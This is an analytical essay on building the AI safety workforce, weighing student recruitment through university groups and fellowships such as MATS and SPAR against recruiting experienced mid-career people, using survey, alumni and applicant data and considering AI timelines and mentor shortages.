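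An organiser at the University of Chicago gave a much longer estimate in 2025. The organiser thought a first research project could save a very junior student about a year, but that getting a job at a good research organisation would probably still take three years or more. Both estimates can be right, because the Chicago one is for somebody like a first-year undergraduate who has never done research, while most of SPAR's best participants have presumably done some.

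In the earlier worked example, a first project that cuts a student's training from four years to three adds a year of useful work if the deadline is year 10, but nothing if it is year 3. A student who needs only nine months of training would have more than two useful years before the year 3 deadline, slightly more than the experienced recruit. So the Chicago estimate supports directing effort to students mainly if timelines are long, as the organiser also concluded, while Kairos's estimate supports directing it to the best students even if timelines are short.

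A first project may not save a year at every university. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that nearly all the undergraduates who wanted to do research with them already had some research experience. They thought a first published AI safety paper would do more to speed up a career. Publishing one from a student group is difficult, though. When the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reviewed its work in July 2026, it expected only two of six projects to produce something publishable, both much later than planned.

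Kairos thinks students now start work in the field sooner mainly because they feel more urgency, and some drop out of university to do so. At least three students at Chicago had dropped out by 2025. Dropping out makes a student available sooner, but the student gives up a qualification and perhaps some technical depth, which could matter if advanced AI takes twenty years to arrive. The students who start soonest are therefore not always the best prepared for a long career, although people who argue for recruiting students tend to claim both advantages.

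### Have newcomers done some of the best work?

Some examples are impressive. Adam Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard, took part in MATS with a mentor from the non-profit Redwood Research, and then took time off from university to work at Redwood, where he has stayed. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp where he would be a teaching assistant. That job led to an internship, for which he took a semester off, and he had an offer from Ajeya Cotra by the time he graduated.

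Marius Hobbhahn is a more complicated example. Somebody gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then a Master's in machine learning, and began a doctorate. He started safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS early in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He was new to safety research when he did some of his most influential work, but he had first encountered the subject about eight years earlier.

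Coefficient Giving's article includes these people because its author thought they were doing important work, so their cases can't show how often students succeed. No one seems to have compared the quality of safety research by how long the researchers had been in the field.

MATS has the closest thing to a test. It reported that mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference. For three later cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares mentors' ratings with information from the fellows' applications, including education level, coding-test scores and, in two of the cohorts, publications. Together, these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and no single feature was a strong predictor every time.

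More educated fellows were therefore not reliably better. That is encouraging for students, but the analysis covers only 55 to 67 people per cohort, all of whom had passed a tough selection process. It also doesn't include years of work experience, so it can't show whether a 22-year-old does as well as somebody with ten years in industry. The evidence supports looking for unusually good newcomers and giving them a chance, but it doesn't show that the average newcomer produces good research quickly.

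### What surveys and alumni data show

University groups came first in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences, ahead of 80,000 Hours (named by 20% of respondents) and effective altruism conferences (12%). This is good evidence that groups have mattered, but weaker evidence that a new group will matter as much or that students are a better investment than experienced people.

The sample included promising people at the start of their careers as well as staff at AI companies and safety organisations. For its similar survey in 2020, Open Philanthropy had chosen people it thought had been influenced fairly recently. That choice probably made that sample younger, and may help explain why its median respondent had first encountered these ideas at 20. Most routes for experienced people also did not exist in 2023, so hardly anyone could have named them.

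A group can also influence people who would have found the field anyway. At Georgia Tech, almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in AI safety had shown an interest early, so the organisers concluded they should spend their time on a few such people. Dinners and one-to-one conversations may have helped those people progress faster, but the group probably did not create their interest.

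The Georgia Tech figures are unusually useful because they separate applicants by stage. Adding up its introductory courses in technical safety and policy for 2025–26 gives:

| Stage | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 151 | 70 | 46% |
| Master's students | 99 | 52 | 53% |
| Doctoral students | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| Not students | 73 | 27 | 37% |

Nearly six in ten of the people accepted were not undergraduates, and about one in six was not a student at all. A university group can therefore recruit some of the same people as a mid-career programme. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs, but the group did not break them down by career stage. Only about half of the technical participants were still attending at the end of the course, compared with 85% of the policy participants.

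Fellowship data have the same gap. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of 72 respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The summary does not compare students with people who had earlier careers.

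MATS's applicants became somewhat more qualified. Between its sixth and ninth cohorts, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% and the share with a Bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The reported doctoral share of 8% for summer 2026 is probably a data error, since that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%. Education is also a poor measure of age or experience, since a 45-year-old engineer may have only a Bachelor's degree.

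### Are groups cheap and hard to restart?

A student group can start with few resources. The founders of the group at the University of British Columbia hoped to interest one to three students, but had more than 50 people in their programmes in the first year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they judged the effect on members' careers "significant but not huge". Until early 2026, Kairos supported groups around the world and ran SPAR with only three employees.

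The cost of each career change is less clear. Kairos found about 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each one, so Kairos considers the figure conservative. It had trained over 600 people in its first year alone, so those 80 are at most about 13% of its trainees, though many of the rest were presumably still studying.

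Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves, because many of the people had not used any other organisation's programmes. With the new funding, student programmes have to meet a higher standard. They can no longer rely on being cheap, because $50 million would pay for about 790 career-transition grants at BlueDot's average grant size.

Individual groups are fragile. The founders in British Columbia struggled to find successors even though they knew when they would graduate. A new founder has to speak in public, become known on campus as the AI safety person and give up a lot of time, often with nobody to share the work. The Seeding Initiative found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group.

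But the number of groups grew from 16 to about 70 in roughly two years, and the Seeding Initiative now looks for founders, helps them plan and sometimes does part of the work. So with money and experienced organisers, the movement could probably rebuild much of its network in a couple of years. That delay would be tolerable if AGI were 15 years away but serious if it were four. A funder that expected AGI very soon would have little reason to rebuild the groups at all.

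### Will new recruits ever catch up with AI?

One reader of Coefficient Giving's article, who expected AI to match top experts in 2028, thought perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. For that reason, the reader would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. A student might spend 18 months learning to run experiments, for example, and by then AI might run them better.

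Others replied that much of the value of new people lies outside research, in explaining the risks, helping governments coordinate and building useful tools. They also thought bright students would use AI to learn faster. The reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but pointed out that people who can't contribute to research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators.

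This is a strong objection to long research training, whoever receives it. A 40-year-old accountant who wants to become an interpretability researcher faces the same problem as a student. The objection is therefore a better reason to change what students train for than to stop recruiting them. Most Pathfinder fellows still want research careers, even though Kairos and Constellation think the field needs people to run programmes and organisations more than it needs researchers.

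### Where would future seniors come from?

A field that stops training juniors eventually runs out of people to lead it. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* raises this worry about universities, where researchers have begun to use AI for routine work that graduate students used to do. Doctoral programmes exist partly to train future academics, so professors who save money on assistants may leave their subject with fewer experts.

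AI safety's shortage of supervisors is partly an example of this. Because the field was tiny until recently, few people have eight or ten years' experience in it. If it takes seven years to become a senior researcher, students recruited in 2026 won't be ready until 2033. Bringing in experienced researchers from other fields is the only way to get many more senior people before then, even if they need time to learn AI safety.

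Someone who expects AI to take over safety research in 2027 can reasonably ignore a shortage in 2033, but not if they see a one-in-three chance that this happens much later, because the loss in that case would be large. The danger also depends on how far recruiters cut back. With at least 2,000 fellowship places a year, the field could stop expanding student recruitment for a year or two without running out of juniors. Closing the groups and fellowships would be much riskier.

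### The argument for funding both

Funders have reason to support both routes because returns diminish. The tenth recruiter at the same university, for example, finds fewer good people than the first. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is not enough to justify dividing the money. If each extra dollar spent on the better route always did as much good as the last, a funder who wanted the highest expected impact would put everything into that route, however uncertain it was.

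The two kinds of recruit also make each other more useful. Suppose there are ten mentors who can supervise five juniors each, and 80 good juniors. Thirty juniors have no mentor, so recruiting 20 more adds nothing, while four new mentors would make room for 20 of those waiting. With only 30 juniors, the mentors would have 20 free places, and recruiting more juniors would help more than recruiting mentors. The right balance therefore depends more on which group is currently short than on which was more valuable in the past.

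In 2026 mentors are scarcer than students, at least in technical research. Students are also entering the field with less encouragement. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said recent events in AI had prompted their interest. Most of the increase came from weaker candidates, but Kairos saw more strong ones too. With so many people already applying, paying to find more probably achieves less than it did in 2022.

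This favours spending more of any new money on experienced people, particularly those who could soon supervise others, but not necessarily taking money from students. As Zurek noted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people in their forties have no equivalent of the university group, nothing that reaches large numbers of them, gives them relevant experience before anyone hires them, and can run with a tiny central staff. Until somebody builds one, efforts to recruit experienced people could not make good use of $50 million, though they could have used the much smaller sum that Arkose asked for.

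Students and mid-career applicants, however, want places on existing programmes for similar reasons. In a survey of 123 alumni summarised by MATS (2026), the most commonly named benefits were better research or technical skills, a stronger CV, professional contacts and a reference from a mentor. An engineer from a bank may need the contacts and the reference even more than a student does. But Zurek found that many fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, so some could admit more mid-career applicants without turning students away.

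A larger shift towards experienced people would be justified if most fellows were still looking for work a year after finishing while senior posts stayed empty, or if experienced recruits became mentors within a year or so. The case for students would be stronger if Kairos's estimate of five to nine months held for most participants, not just the most promising, or if student programmes cost less for each additional person they brought into the field.

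Recruiters could collect most of this information without a new study. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and programme participants, and hopes it will eventually track what programmes achieve. If it recorded each person's years of work experience, first contact with AI safety and first job in the field, funders could compare students with experienced entrants directly.
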